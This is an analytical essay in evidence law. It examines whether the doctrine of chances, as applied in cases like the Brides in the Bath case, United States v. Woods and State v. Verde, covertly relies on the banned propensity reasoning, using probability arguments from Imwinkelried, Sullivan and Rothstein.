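# Whether the Doctrine of Chances Is Disguised Character-Propensity Reasoning

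## The ban on character evidence and the argument from repeated accidents

The doctrine of chances is an argument in the law of evidence. According to this argument, when the same unusual misfortune keeps happening around one person, at least one instance probably was not an accident, because that many accidents would be too improbable. To make the argument at a criminal trial, a prosecutor has to tell the jury about incidents for which the accused is not on trial. Common-law courts, meaning those of England and the countries that took their legal systems from it, generally do not let a prosecutor prove guilt by showing that the accused is the kind of person who does such things. Judges who accept the doctrine hold that it proves guilt in a different way, while its critics think it is the same forbidden argument in different words.

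The classic case, from England, is that of George Joseph Smith, who went through marriage ceremonies with eight women, three of whom died in the bath. Sir Henry Brooke, a retired appeal judge, sets out the facts in *The Brides in the Bath* (2016). Bessie Mundy died at Herne Bay in July 1912, Alice Burnham at Blackpool in December 1913, and Margaret Lofty in London in December 1914, the day after her wedding. Each had recently made a will in Smith's favour and had gone with him to a doctor, who heard about fits, frailty or headaches. Coroners' juries found that the deaths of Mundy and Burnham were accidental.

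The prosecution charged Smith only with Mundy's murder. Nobody ever clearly established how any of the women had died, and his defence was that all three deaths were accidents. On the second morning of the trial, the prosecutor asked the judge to let him prove the deaths of Burnham and Lofty as well. He said he wanted to rebut the defence of accident, not to show that Smith was likely to have committed all three murders. The judge agreed, and the jury convicted Smith after twenty-two minutes.

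In the appeal judgment, *Rex v. Smith* (1915), Lord Reading, the Lord Chief Justice, upheld the ruling because the evidence tended to show that the act charged "was committed with design". Smith's lawyers also argued that, at most, the prosecution should have been allowed to prove only that two other women had died in their baths. Lord Reading rejected this too. The jury therefore had evidence about the wills, the money and the visits to doctors, as well as the number of drownings.

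Lord Reading took the governing principle from *Makin v. Attorney-General for New South Wales* (1894), a case about infants' bodies buried in a garden. Lord Herschell had said there that the prosecution may not prove other crimes to suggest that the accused is a person likely, from his conduct or character, to have committed this one, but may prove them if they bear on whether the acts charged "were designed or accidental". He added, in a passage that Brooke quotes, that these principles are easy to state but that the line between them is often very difficult to draw. Smith's case shows the difficulty. The jury heard about the deaths of Burnham and Lofty as evidence of design, yet it is hard to hear about them without concluding that Smith was a man who murdered his wives.

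### Rule 404(b) and its list of purposes

American federal courts apply a written version of the same principle, Rule 404(b) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (United States Code, 2023). Paragraph (b)(1) bars evidence of "any other crime, wrong, or act" when it is offered "to prove a person's character" in order to show that the person "acted in accordance with the character" on a particular occasion. Under paragraph (b)(2), a court may still admit the evidence for a different purpose. The purposes listed there include showing who committed the act, what the person knew, intended or planned, what motive or opportunity the person had, and that the event was not a mistake or an accident.

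The charged event is the incident for which the accused is on trial, and other-acts evidence is evidence of other incidents. Character evidence is evidence of a person's disposition, offered to show that the person acted in line with it on a particular occasion. So the ban does not apply when disposition is itself the thing to be proved. If someone sues a car's owner for lending it to an incompetent driver, for example, the driver's competence is part of the claim, and the parties may offer evidence about it.

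The list in (b)(2) includes "lack of accident." Whether that lets in evidence like that in Smith's case depends on what the list is for, and American courts disagree about this. Some treat it in practice as a list of exceptions, so once the prosecutor names a listed purpose, the evidence can come in even if it serves that purpose only through the accused's character. Others treat it as a list of examples of uses for other-acts evidence that never involved character.

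*Character Assassination*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, illustrates such a use with a stolen key. If the accused stole the key to a business and someone later used that key to rob it, the theft shows that the accused was able to get in, without requiring anyone to think of him as a thief by nature. The article also describes what happens under the looser reading. Police find cocaine in a car after the driver has escaped on foot. Almost two years later they arrest a man whose only defence is that he was not the driver. The trial judge lets the jury hear about his ten-year-old drug conviction as proof of "knowledge" and "intent", although neither is in dispute. According to the article, many federal appeals courts call Rule 404(b) a rule of "inclusion" and routinely approve rulings like this one. The Third, Fourth and Seventh Circuits had by then begun to require an explicit chain of reasoning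 in which no step relies on propensity.

The drafting history partly supports both readings. The advisory committee that wrote the rule explained in its notes that evidence offered for another purpose "does not fall within the prohibition", which fits the stricter courts' view that a use the ban never covered needs no exception. But the House Judiciary Committee then changed the wording of the second sentence, saying that the new version placed greater emphasis on admissibility. The legal scholar Hillel Bavli (2022), in *An Objective-Chance Exception to the Rule Against Character Evidence*, considers the exceptions reading a plain misinterpretation, and on the text he seems to be right. Since 2020 the rule has also required prosecutors to give written notice of the permitted purpose and the reasoning behind it. In its note, the committee describes this as a duty to articulate a "non-propensity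 purpose".

On the strict reading, "lack of accident" is only the name of a conclusion, and a court has to examine the reasoning the jury would use to reach it. The Oregon Supreme Court took that approach in *State v. Skillicorn* (2021), applying a state rule with nearly the same wording. Prosecutors need the doctrine of chances only on this reading. If the list were a set of exceptions, a prosecutor could simply write "lack of accident" on the notice, without any theory about coincidence.

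Evidence that is allowed by Rule 404(b) must still pass Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweigh its value as proof. The word "substantially" makes admission more likely. The committee's notes define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis".

### What is wrong with reasoning from character

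Propensity reasoning takes two steps. The evidence scholar Edward Imwinkelried, whose analysis the Oregon Supreme Court adopts, identifies a separate danger in each.

In Smith's case, jurors would move from act to disposition by inferring from the deaths of Burnham and Lofty that Smith was a man who killed wives for their money. This is an intermediate inference between the evidence and the fact in dispute, and the danger is that jurors stop there. They may convict him for being a wife-killer, or for the two deaths outside the charge, whatever they think of the evidence about Mundy.

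The step from disposition to the charged event would then be the inference that Smith, being such a man, drowned Mundy. The danger here is that jurors may overestimate how well a trait predicts what someone did on a particular day, since people do not behave uniformly.

The Oregon court counts a specific tendency, such as a tendency to commit burglary, as character, just as it counts a general tendency to commit crimes. So a prosecutor could not avoid the ban by arguing, without judging Smith's morals, only that he had a tendency to drown his wives.

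Character does have value as evidence, and the usual authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michelson v. United States* (1948). Solomon Michelson, on trial for bribing a revenue agent, called witnesses to his good reputation, and the prosecutor asked them whether they had heard of his arrest 27 years earlier for receiving stolen goods. The Court allowed the question because Michelson had raised the subject of his character himself. Justice Jackson wrote that courts bar the prosecution from raising it first because character is "said to weigh too much with the jury", not because it is irrelevant. He also pointed out that an accused person may offer evidence of good character because character bears on the probability of guilt.

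Everyone agrees that the deaths of Burnham and Lofty were powerful evidence against Smith. Character evidence can be powerful too, so the strength of the evidence cannot show that the doctrine of chances avoids reasoning from character.

Bavli treats overvaluing the evidence and punishing the person as the two forms of unfair prejudice at the centre of the rule. Courts give further reasons, including the presumption of innocence. A juror who knows about the accused's other misconduct may be unwilling to presume anything in the accused's favour, or may worry less about a mistaken conviction because the accused has done other wrongs. Either reaction weakens the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt, even if no one has decided to lower the standard.

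An older worry is that the evidence will surprise the accused. In *Hampden's Trial* (1684) the judges said that in a forgery case they would hear evidence only of the forgery charged, and would not allow "any raking into men's course of life" to find matters the accused could not be ready to answer. This worry has lost some of its force because prosecutors now have to disclose much of their evidence before trial. A judge can also deal with surprise by postponing the trial, which is partly why the drafters of Rule 403 left it off their list of dangers. The Oregon Supreme Court still thinks surprise is a concern. In the case before it, the prosecutor had raised the other-acts evidence on the morning of trial.

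Evidence of other incidents also creates a trial within a trial. Before a jury can draw anything from another incident, it has to decide what happened and whether the accused had a part in it. This takes time and pulls attention away from the charge. Smith's trial, for example, was on one count of murder, but Brooke reports 264 exhibits and police statements from 130 witnesses in 40 towns.

Some of the reasons for the ban on character evidence apply however the jury reasons. Once the judge admits the other incidents, the accused has to answer for them and the court has to spend days on them, whatever the prosecutor's theory of relevance. If the doctrine of chances does avoid relying on character, it addresses the two dangers that Imwinkelried attaches to propensity reasoning. It does much less about surprise or trials within trials, which a judge would still have to weigh under Rule 403.

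### Wigmore's hunter

The standard American statement of the doctrine comes from John Henry Wigmore's treatise on evidence, which the Oregon Supreme Court quotes at length. Wigmore imagines two hunters, A and B. When a bullet from B's gun whistles past A's head, A is willing to believe that B aimed badly or tripped. Shortly afterwards the same thing happens again, and the third time the bullet hits him. Wigmore writes that A will now immediately conclude that B shot at him deliberately, because three inadvertent shootings in a row, in similar circumstances, are extremely unlikely.

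Wigmore reasoned that accident is an abnormal cause for a gun going off in someone's direction. It may well explain one instance, but each further instance makes it a worse explanation of the whole series and makes deliberate aim, a more ordinary cause, more plausible. He treated the conclusion as a probability, "perhaps not a certainty", whose strength depends on how easily the act could recur innocently within a limited time. He offered no figures and described the reasoning as a "rough and instinctive process".

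The example is persuasive, and A seems to reach his conclusion without asking whether B is a violent man. But he does come to believe that B wants to shoot him. The three shots had the same shooter and the same target and came within a short time, so a single grudge would explain them, and motive is one of the purposes listed in Rule 404(b)(2). Smith's case is less straightforward because three different women died in three different places over nearly two and a half years. The links between their deaths are Smith and the money he stood to gain each time.

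### Prior probability and likelihood ratio

Wigmore's argument turns on how improbable the accidents are, and improbability of that kind is easy to misread. An example with coins shows how.

A jar holds ninety-nine ordinary coins and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking at it, tosses it five times, and gets heads every time. Is it the two-headed coin?

The prior probability of a hypothesis is how probable it is before the evidence in question comes in. For the two-headed coin that is 1 in 100, or odds of 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true. A two-headed coin is certain to give five heads. An ordinary coin gives five heads one time in 32. The likelihood ratio is therefore 32, and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds:

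(1 to 99) × 32 = 32 to 99

The probability that the coin is two-headed is therefore about 24 per cent. An ordinary coin would produce such a run only about 3 per cent of the time, but the odds are still roughly three to one that this coin is ordinary, because two-headed coins were so rare in the jar. After five more heads, the likelihood ratio for all ten is 1,024, and the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to about 91 per cent.

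This way of reasoning is called Bayesian inference, which Bavli describes as a set of rules for combining prior beliefs with new evidence. It fits the law's definition of relevance. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, which it does whenever its likelihood ratio is not 1.

The improbability of repeated accidents has to be weighed against the improbability of the alternative. Three accidental drownings among one man's wives are extremely improbable, but so, before any evidence comes in, is a man who murders three wives. The argument against Smith succeeds only if murder explains the deaths so much better than accident that the difference outweighs the rarity of such murderers.

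A run of heads is evidence about the coin because its second head is a fixed property, present on every toss. In Smith's case, the alternative to accident is that he killed his wives, and it is not obvious that this hypothesis can connect the three deaths without also attributing a fixed property to him. Imwinkelried maintains that jurors can go directly from the other incidents to the improbability of coincidence, without considering what sort of person the accused is. Paul Rothstein, in *The doctrine of chances, brides of the bath*, argues that propensity reasoning is a necessary step in the jury's inference. The question is whether the improbability of the coincidence replaces the step through disposition or conceals it.

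## The view that the inference does not use character

Imwinkelried thinks the doctrine of chances relies on the improbability of coincidence instead of an inference about the accused's disposition. He supports the ban on character evidence and has defended the doctrine on this ground for some thirty years. In *The Use of Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct to Prove Mens Rea* (1990), an article about the guilty state of mind that most crimes require, he complained that courts were letting prosecutors routinely use the doctrine to prove intent, and he called this a grave threat to the ban. He thinks the doctrine avoids character reasoning only if courts hold prosecutors to its conditions.

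### Two chains of inference

In *The Evidentiary Issue Crystalized by the Cosby and Weinstein Scandals*, Imwinkelried (2019) describes the two kinds of reasoning as chains, each with one intermediate inference.

| | Character reasoning | Doctrine of chances |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The accused's other misdeeds | The accused's involvement in other, similar losses |
| Intermediate inference | The accused has a bad character | So many losses would be an extraordinary coincidence |
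| Conclusion | The accused acted in character and committed the offence charged | One or some of the losses were not accidents |

Character reasoning requires the jury to accept that the accused did something wrong on another occasion, whereas the doctrine of chances can start from events that look innocent one at a time. The prosecutor has to show only that the accused had a significant connection with those events, for example by living in the houses that burned down or looking after the children who died. When Smith's trial began, nobody had proved that he killed Burnham or Lofty. On Imwinkelried's account nobody had to, because the jury could consider all three deaths together and ask whether so many accidents were believable.

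His main American example is *United States v. Woods*, a 1973 federal appeals court decision. Martha Woods was on trial for murdering Paul, an infant she was adopting. The apparent cause of death was cyanosis, or lack of oxygen, and she said it was an accident. The prosecutor proved that over twenty-five years, nine children in her custody or to whom she had access had suffered at least twenty episodes of cyanosis, and that seven had died. The court acknowledged that the evidence was not enough to prove a crime against any single child; accident or natural causes seemed a remote possibility only when all the episodes were considered together.

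In the 1990 article, Imwinkelried illustrates the jury's task in *Woods* with invented figures. He supposes that 2 per cent of American children had an accidental episode of cyanosis during those twenty-five years, and that 20 per cent of the children in Woods's custody had an episode. Jurors can compare the two percentages without forming any opinion of Woods. Imwinkelried likens this to a negligence claim in which the injured person cannot show exactly what the defendant did, and the jury has to decide whether negligence is the most likely cause of the injury.

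So jurors do not need to consider what sort of person the accused is, and should be less tempted to convict on that basis. Imwinkelried admits that some jurors will consider it anyway. He answers that this can happen whenever a jury hears about other misconduct, for whatever purpose, and that under the doctrine neither the prosecutor nor the judge may encourage it. A prosecutor relying on the doctrine may talk about probability and plausibility but not about the "kind" of person on trial.

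*A Brief Essay Defending the Doctrine of Objective Chances* (2020) uses two extreme defendants to argue that the inference does not depend on character. If the conditions for the doctrine are not met, a prosecutor cannot use it even against someone as evil as the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer. If they are met, a prosecutor can use it against Mother Teresa, even after witnesses have given uncontradicted evidence of her good character. Imwinkelried restates the argument in *Admitting Evidence of an Accused's Uncharged Misconduct* (2021).

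This argument is good but limited. Mother Teresa's reputation would make jurors slower to believe that she had killed anyone, but it would also make them slower to accept fingerprint evidence against her, and nobody thinks fingerprints are character evidence. The example shows that a run of deaths can count against someone the jury had previously thought nothing bad about. It leaves open what jurors persuaded by the run must then believe about her to conclude that she caused a particular death.

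Imwinkelried's other reason is that jurors do not have to predict conduct from character. Character usually matters less than the situation, according to psychological studies he cites. Under the doctrine, jurors use common sense and experience to decide whether it is more plausible that every event was innocent or that one or more involved a crime. Judges routinely tell juries to reason this way about all sorts of evidence.

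In 1990 Imwinkelried concluded that jurors were less likely to overvalue the evidence. By 2021 he was calling that risk "absent", which seems too strong. Jurors have everyday experience of baths, but few know how often children in one household stop breathing. A juror who never thinks about Woods's character can still overvalue the evidence by guessing the normal rate too low, and Imwinkelried himself notes that the court in *Woods* did not require any data on that rate.

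### Similarity and frequency

Two conditions are meant to keep the argument about coincidence. The incidents must be similar, and the accused must have been involved in more of them than an ordinary innocent person would be. (Whether the accused must also claim that the other incidents were accidents is a separate dispute, on which Imwinkelried has changed his mind.)

Similarity determines which events to count, because unrelated misfortunes happen to everyone and a list of them is not a coincidence. In *People v. Winkler* (2020), the defendant was on trial for murdering his wife and said he had stabbed her in self-defence. His previous wife had died in a traffic accident in suspicious circumstances. A California court refused to apply the doctrine because it considered a stabbing and a car crash too different to count together.

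Similarity also makes a series more surprising, because an innocent person is less likely to face several incidents that share many details. False complaints against teachers may be fairly common, for example, but false complaints that agree on four or five details are probably rarer, so it would take fewer of them to raise suspicion.

To apply the condition about frequency, the judge estimates how often a similar but innocent person would experience such events and checks whether the accused has experienced them more often. Imwinkelried allows several sources for the estimate. A judge may know from common experience that most people lose a spouse in the bath at most once. The accused may have experienced so many events that no expert is needed, as he thinks was true in *Woods*. In other cases the prosecutor may have to call an epidemiologist or produce a school district's records of complaints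 against its teachers.

The comparison has to be with people in the same position. A nurse on a large ward has more potential accusers than most people do, and a rich person or a politician seeking re-election is a more tempting target. If the judge has no information about an important factor like these, Imwinkelried would exclude the evidence, because jurors might "default to forbidden character reasoning". His defence of the doctrine therefore depends heavily on the estimate, since he thinks that without one jurors are likely to reason from character, as the critics say.

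His own examples set a low threshold. If an innocent person could normally expect one complaint, he writes, the complaint behind the charge and one other are enough to meet it. But if complaints fell at random and averaged one per person, about a quarter of innocent people would receive two or more, so receiving two would not be an extraordinary coincidence. The argument works only if innocent people would very rarely reach the accused's total, and exceeding the average does not show that.

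Even a very large excess of incidents is evidence against chance, not direct evidence of crime. Children in one home may share an illness, and a house with faulty wiring may catch fire twice. Imwinkelried's conditions do not rule out such causes, so the prosecutor has to address them with other evidence.

### One or some of the incidents

Imwinkelried deliberately keeps the conclusion of his second chain weak. If the coincidence is too great to believe, then at least one of the incidents was not an accident, but it doesn't follow that all of them were crimes or that the charged event was. He writes that nothing in the logic of the doctrine "singles out the charged incident", and he wants judges to stop prosecutors from arguing as if it did. He says prosecutors may at most call the coincidence "some evidence" of the crime charged.

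This is a large concession in Smith's case. Suppose the jury was certain that at least one of the three deaths was murder, but knew nothing to distinguish Mundy's from the other two. The probability that Smith murdered Mundy could then be as low as one in three, which is far too low to convict him of her murder.

Imwinkelried accepts that the doctrine may not support a conviction by itself. In *Woods* the prosecutor also called a forensic pathologist, Vincent DiMaio, who put the probability that someone had killed Paul at 75 per cent. Imwinkelried thinks that without this testimony the evidence might have been legally insufficient, meaning that no reasonable jury could have convicted on it. Unlike the history of the other children, DiMaio's opinion was about Paul, but 75 per cent is not proof beyond reasonable doubt. The history could make up the difference only by making it more probable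 that someone had killed Paul in particular. The problem of getting from the series to the single case therefore remains even when the coincidence only supports other evidence.

Imwinkelried also uses this concession to answer the critics. As he understands them, they think the doctrine has to assume a constant trait that links all the incidents. In *An Evidentiary Paradox*, Imwinkelried (2006) replied that this assumption would require the conclusion that every incident was a crime. He argued that the doctrine doesn't need the assumption because it concludes only that one or some of the incidents were crimes. In his 2019 article, he repeats the reply and accuses the critics of attributing a "simplistic, thoroughgoing determinism" to the doctrine.

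The reply answers anyone who thinks the doctrine assumes an unvarying trait, but ordinary character reasoning does not assume one either. A prosecutor who calls a man violent means that he is more likely than other people to attack someone, and such a man can go years without attacking anyone. A tendency of this kind is compatible with a series in which only some of the incidents were crimes. The reply therefore does not refute Rothstein's view that the jury's inference relies on propensity at some point.

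Imwinkelried's argument is strongest when the dispute is about the whole series, because the question is then whether "one or some of these were not accidents." An insurer deciding whether to investigate a customer's five fires could stop at that conclusion, but a criminal jury usually has to go further and reach a verdict on a particular event.

### From accidents to accusations

Courts first used the doctrine to show that a loss was not an accident, and later to show that the accused had a guilty state of mind. For instance, a driver may say he did not know drugs were hidden in his car. This might well be true once, but it is harder to believe if police have found drugs in cars he was driving on two other occasions.

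Imwinkelried also defends a third use, which he calls proof of identity. Pennsylvania prosecutors who had charged the comedian Bill Cosby with an offence against one woman wanted the jury to hear about incidents involving nineteen others. Here the improbable event is a false accusation rather than an accident. The argument is that so many people are unlikely to have independently made up similar stories, so one or more of the complaints are true. Prosecutors hardly need this argument in federal sexual-assault trials, where other rules let them argue openly from disposition, but most states have not adopted those rules.

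The main precedent is the English case *R v Boardman* (1975). Several pupils accused a headmaster of sexual misconduct, and the House of Lords allowed one boy's account to support another's. Lord Cross reasoned that coincidence becomes a less likely explanation as the number of accusers grows and the similarities between their stories become more striking.

The doctrine of chances differs from proof by modus operandi, an offender's distinctive method, though the two are easy to confuse. If a burglar leaves the same comic verse on the wall of every house, one other burglary can be enough to identify him, because two burglars are unlikely to do this. The doctrine of chances does not need a distinctive method, but it does need enough accusers. Imwinkelried imagines five people in one area who each have a motorcycle stolen from the driveway at night within two months, and who each pick out the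 same man at a line-up. Stealing a motorcycle this way is not unusual, but it seems unlikely that all five owners would mistakenly identify the same man.

The inference depends on false accusations being independent of each other. If the chance of one false accusation is 1 in 100, the chance of two is 1 in 10,000 only if the first does not make the second more likely. Imwinkelried discusses two ways it might. Accusers may agree on a story, or publicity about one accusation may affect another person's memory. A woman who met Cosby a decade earlier might misremember the meeting after months of news reports, without intending to lie. English judges generally leave the possibility of collusion to the jury, while the High Court of Australia has held that a judge who sees a genuine possibility of it must exclude the evidence.

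The motorcycle example shows that independence can fail without collusion or publicity. If one thief took all five motorcycles and happened to look like the accused, the five owners could all mistake the accused for the thief, even if they had never heard of one another. Their five identifications would then be much weaker evidence than they seem.

Accusations also weaken the contrast between the starting points of Imwinkelried's two chains of inference. In the accident cases the jury hears of events that might be innocent, but in a case like Cosby's it hears witnesses describe assaults. Imwinkelried relies on this testimony to answer the objection that mere accusations are too flimsy to admit. He points out that prosecutors do not simply tell the jury how many complaints there were, and that in *Boardman* each boy gave evidence himself. This does make the evidence more substantial, but it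 also means that the jury starts, as in character reasoning, from testimony about the accused's other misdeeds. A juror who believes one of these witnesses does not need an argument about coincidence to conclude that the accused is a man who assaults women.

### Sullivan's appeal to likelihood

The legal scholar Sean Sullivan defends the view more formally. Rothstein describes Sullivan's *Probative Inference from Phenomenal Coincidence* (2015) as an attempt to provide a sound method of calculating the odds and to show that prosecutors can offer the evidence without propensity reasoning. Bavli, who disagrees with Sullivan, lists the article among works that treat the doctrine as separate from character evidence. Sullivan's *A Likelihood Story* (2019) sets out a general theory of legal proof that could support such a defence.

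On this theory, fact-finders should compare how well rival accounts explain the evidence and leave out prior probabilities. Sullivan illustrates it with two cups that look the same. One contains five white marbles and one red, and the other contains five red and one white. He picks a cup, and someone draws a white marble from it. Most people guess that he picked the cup with more white marbles, because it would produce a white marble five times as often as the other. They do so without asking how likely he was to choose either cup. Sullivan thinks it makes little sense to assign a probability to his deliberate choice of cup, and he argues that the same is true of a decision to commit a crime.

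Sullivan also has a moral reason for leaving prior probabilities out. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), a juror told the others that he thought the defendant was guilty because the defendant was Mexican. Sullivan argues that if jurors are supposed to start from their own sense of how likely guilt is, this juror was only doing what the theory requires, and he would need less evidence to convict a Mexican than to convict anyone else. He thinks telling jurors to start from even odds would not solve the problem, because people cannot simply replace their beliefs.

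Two versions of a case about a bus illustrate his distinction between a prior probability and evidence. A blue bus forces a driver off the road. In one version, the only information is that a certain company owns 80 per cent of the blue buses in the area. In the other, a logbook that is right 80 per cent of the time records one of the company's buses on that road just before the accident. The company would own the same share of the buses whether or not it was responsible, so its share is only a prior probability. The logbook entry is evidence because it is four times as probable if the company's bus was there as if another bus was. When the psychologist Gary Wells tried both versions on subjects, they thought the company equally likely to be responsible in each, but often held it liable in the logbook version and rarely in the other.

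Sullivan compares a person's character to the company's share of the buses. Character is how someone generally behaves, and it existed before the event in question. He reads the ban on character evidence as, at least in part, a ban on using prior probabilities based on character.

A defender of the doctrine of chances could use this theory to argue that the jury in Smith's case does not reason from his propensity to kill. The jury compares the hypothesis that all three drownings were accidents with the hypothesis that they were not. Three drownings are extremely improbable if nobody caused them and much less surprising if somebody did, so the likelihood ratio is very large. Sullivan's model requires a ratio of at least ten for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Smith's propensity would affect only the prior odds, which the jury never uses. The argument therefore does not depend on jurors ignoring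 his propensity.

Leaving out prior odds can lead to error because, as the jar of coins showed, a hypothesis can have a large likelihood ratio in its favour and still be improbable. Sullivan could answer that drawing a coin is a random process, and he does allow prior probabilities for random processes. But men who murder three wives are rare whether or not murder is a deliberate choice. A jury that ignored how rare they are could convict a man because the likelihood ratio was high, even though he was probably innocent.

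Sullivan also admits that whether a fact is evidence or information about prior probability can depend on the question being asked. For example, a driver says that she crashed because her brakes failed, and the other side shows that brakes rarely fail. That fact is information about prior probability if the question is whether her brakes failed, but it is evidence if the question is whether she drove carelessly, because a crash would be improbable if she had driven carefully. The rarity of accidental drowning can likewise be either one, depending on whether the jury is asking about Mundy alone or about all three women.

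### The step to the charged event

The doctrine of chances best suits a question about all three women, but Smith's jury had to decide whether he murdered Mundy. Sullivan distinguishes the logbook from the company's share of the buses by asking whether the information would have been any different if the company had not been responsible. In Smith's case, the question is whether Burnham and Lofty would still have died in their baths if he had not murdered Mundy. If nothing connects the three deaths, what happened to Mundy made no difference to the other two, so those deaths are not evidence about hers.

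The conclusion that one or some of the deaths were murder does not provide the connection. One of Sullivan's own calculations, which he uses to argue against starting from even odds, helps show why. A juror who thinks it 50 per cent likely that a defendant committed each of two unrelated murders must think it 75 per cent likely that he committed at least one, but the probability for each murder is still 50 per cent. Adding more unrelated charges would bring the probability that he committed at least one close to certainty without making any single charge more probable.

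So Imwinkelried and Sullivan need a way to infer the charged event from the coincidence without relying on disposition. A grudge can provide one, as in Wigmore's hunting example, and so can a plan, as when a landlord sets several fires as parts of one insurance fraud he worked out in advance. It is harder to infer in this way that Smith drowned Mundy, because he does not seem to have had a grudge against all three women, and a plan to kill whichever woman he married next is difficult to distinguish from a disposition to kill wives for money.

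## The view that the inference depends on propensity

Rothstein (1995) thinks the difficulty in Smith's case arises whenever a prosecutor relies on the doctrine of chances. He makes this argument in *Intellectual Coherence in an Evidence Code*, as part of a wider complaint about the Federal Rules of Evidence. The drafters wanted rulings to be uniform and predictable, but he thinks some of the rules contradict themselves, so a judge can cite the text for either ruling. One of his two examples is Rule 404(b), which bars other acts as proof of character but permits them as proof of things like intent. Proving those things often seems to require the same inference from character. The doctrine of chances was supposed to remove the contradiction by replacing that inference with a judgment about probability, but Rothstein concludes that it fails to do so.

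His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Repeated accusations are evidence of guilt only if a guilty person is more likely than an innocent person to be accused repeatedly.
2. A guilty person is more likely to be accused repeatedly only because guilty people tend to repeat the crime.
3. The argument from repeated accusations therefore depends on a tendency to repeat the crime, which is propensity.

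Premise 1 is hard to dispute because it only restates the likelihood ratio. If guilty and innocent people were equally likely to attract several accusations, the ratio would be 1 and the accusations would be irrelevant under Rule 401.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2. When there is only one charge, "guilty" has to mean guilty of the charged event, so in Smith's case the comparison is between a man who murdered Mundy and a man whose wife drowned by accident. Almost everyone would say the murderer is more likely to lose two more wives in the bath. But if murdering one wife were no evidence of how a man would treat the next, the two men would be equally likely to lose another wife this way, and the deaths of Burnham and Lofty would not help a jury decide which of the two Smith was.

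Suppose that one in every hundred drownings of this kind is a murder, and that nothing connects one drowning with another. The probability that Smith murdered Mundy is then 1 per cent, and remains so after the jury hears about Burnham and Lofty. The probability that all three deaths were accidents is about 97 per cent, because three murders would then be an even greater coincidence than three accidents. Hardly anyone believes this about Smith. Rothstein's explanation is that people don't accept the assumption that the deaths were unconnected, because they take it for granted that a man who has done this once is apt to do it again.

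### A claim about logic

In his 2015 reply to Sullivan, Rothstein argues that propensity is a necessary step in the inference that judges tell jurors to make. This differs from the common criticism that jurors will think about the accused's character whatever the judge tells them. A judge can try to prevent that with careful instructions, but they would not answer Rothstein's objection, because a juror who followed them perfectly would still rely on propensity.

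He concedes to Sullivan that the doctrine, in any logically acceptable form, correctly describes when other-acts evidence is relevant and how much it proves. He denies only that it can do so without relying on propensity, though he doubts that this is necessarily the kind of propensity the rule was meant to exclude.

The defence built on Sullivan's theory placed Smith's propensity in the prior odds, which the jury never uses. If Rothstein is right, the likelihood ratio also depends on that propensity. To judge how probable the other two drownings are if Smith murdered Mundy, a juror needs some idea of how likely a man who murders one wife is to murder others.

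Sullivan could avoid this by comparing two larger hypotheses, that all three drownings were accidents and that all three were murders. That ratio is enormous even without any assumption about repetition. But if nothing connects the deaths, three murders are also very improbable to begin with. On the invented figures, the odds still favor three accidents over three murders by nearly a million to one after the jury has taken all three drownings into account, so a jury could accept the murders only by ignoring the prior odds.

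Rothstein and Coleman (2024), in *Prior Racist Acts and the Character Evidence Ban in Hate Crime Prosecutions*, restate the argument with an imaginary defendant called Kaleb. He is on trial for murdering a business rival with his car, and the prosecutor has evidence that he may have killed another rival the same way. Given the earlier death, the jury has to ask how likely Kaleb is to be innocent this time, and how likely he is to have killed on purpose. (The earlier death is evidence of guilt if it raises the probability of guilt, even if innocence is still more probable.) Without statistics, jurors would have to estimate these probabilities from their own beliefs about how people who kill their rivals behave. Rothstein had written in 2015 that such a belief could be called other things, but "at bottom it is a propensity".

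The 2024 article is more cautious than his reply to Sullivan. It says that jurors who lack data are likely to use something like propensity reasoning, not that they must. But I doubt that data would make much difference.

The rate at which people who have killed one rival go on to kill another would simply measure the tendency Rothstein describes.

Rothstein and Coleman cite Myrna Raeder, who wrote in a 1996 article on evidence of domestic violence that it was "difficult to respond to" Rothstein's observation. They also report that a chair of the advisory committee on the evidence rules gave the doctrine of chances as an example of a permitted purpose that is "bound up" with propensity.

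### Imwinkelried's reply and the problem of relevance

Imwinkelried responds to Rothstein by drawing a modest conclusion, that one or some of the incidents were deliberate. He thinks this conclusion does not require a trait that persists throughout the series. In 2006 he added that disproving chance raises the probability of the competing explanations "to a degree", and that some of those explanations do not involve propensity.

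Critics answer that this preserves the inference's logic but not its relevance. Smith's jury had to decide how Mundy died. The claim that at least one of the three women was murdered is relevant to that decision only if it changes the probability that Mundy was murdered.

If a reliable witness had overheard Smith admit to killing at least one of the three women, without saying which, the probability that he murdered Mundy would rise from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent on the invented figures. But the prosecutor had no such witness, and under the doctrine the jury has to infer from the drownings themselves that at least one was murder. If nothing connects the drownings, the probability of at least one murder is only about 3 per cent, and the probability that he murdered Mundy is still 1 per cent.

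So on these figures, even Imwinkelried's modest conclusion requires a connection between the deaths. His reply shows that the connection need not be strong enough to imply that every death was a murder, but not that the jury can reach his conclusion without one. Rothstein claims that the connection is propensity.

### Garland on probability

Garland (2021), in *The Doctrine of Chances is Ready to Be Overturned*, makes the objection about relevance from a Utah lawyer's point of view. She argues that the doctrine rests on a misunderstanding of probability, and that evidence admitted under it "often lacks relevance except as propensity evidence".

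She criticizes *State v. Verde* (2012), a sexual-assault case in which the Utah Supreme Court adopted the doctrine. The court started from the premise that an innocent person is unlikely to be accused of sexual assault, just as a man is unlikely to take someone else's horse by mistake. It reasoned that as such events accumulate, "the probability of coincidence decreases", and the defendant is more likely to have committed one or more of the acts.

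This can be true without helping the jury. In Sullivan's calculation about unrelated murders, each extra charge made it more likely that the defendant had committed at least one murder, but did not make any particular charge more probable. The same is true of unconnected accusations.

The court in *Verde* also required each accusation to be independent. This requirement makes sense if it means that the accusers must not have colluded, but not if it means that the alleged crimes must be unconnected. The accusations support one another only if the crimes are connected, so that if the man committed one, he is more likely to have committed the others. The court's explanation leaves this connection out, so Garland's criticism is fair to *Verde* as written. A court could repair the reasoning by saying what the connection is, but it would then have to decide whether the connection is a matter of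 character.

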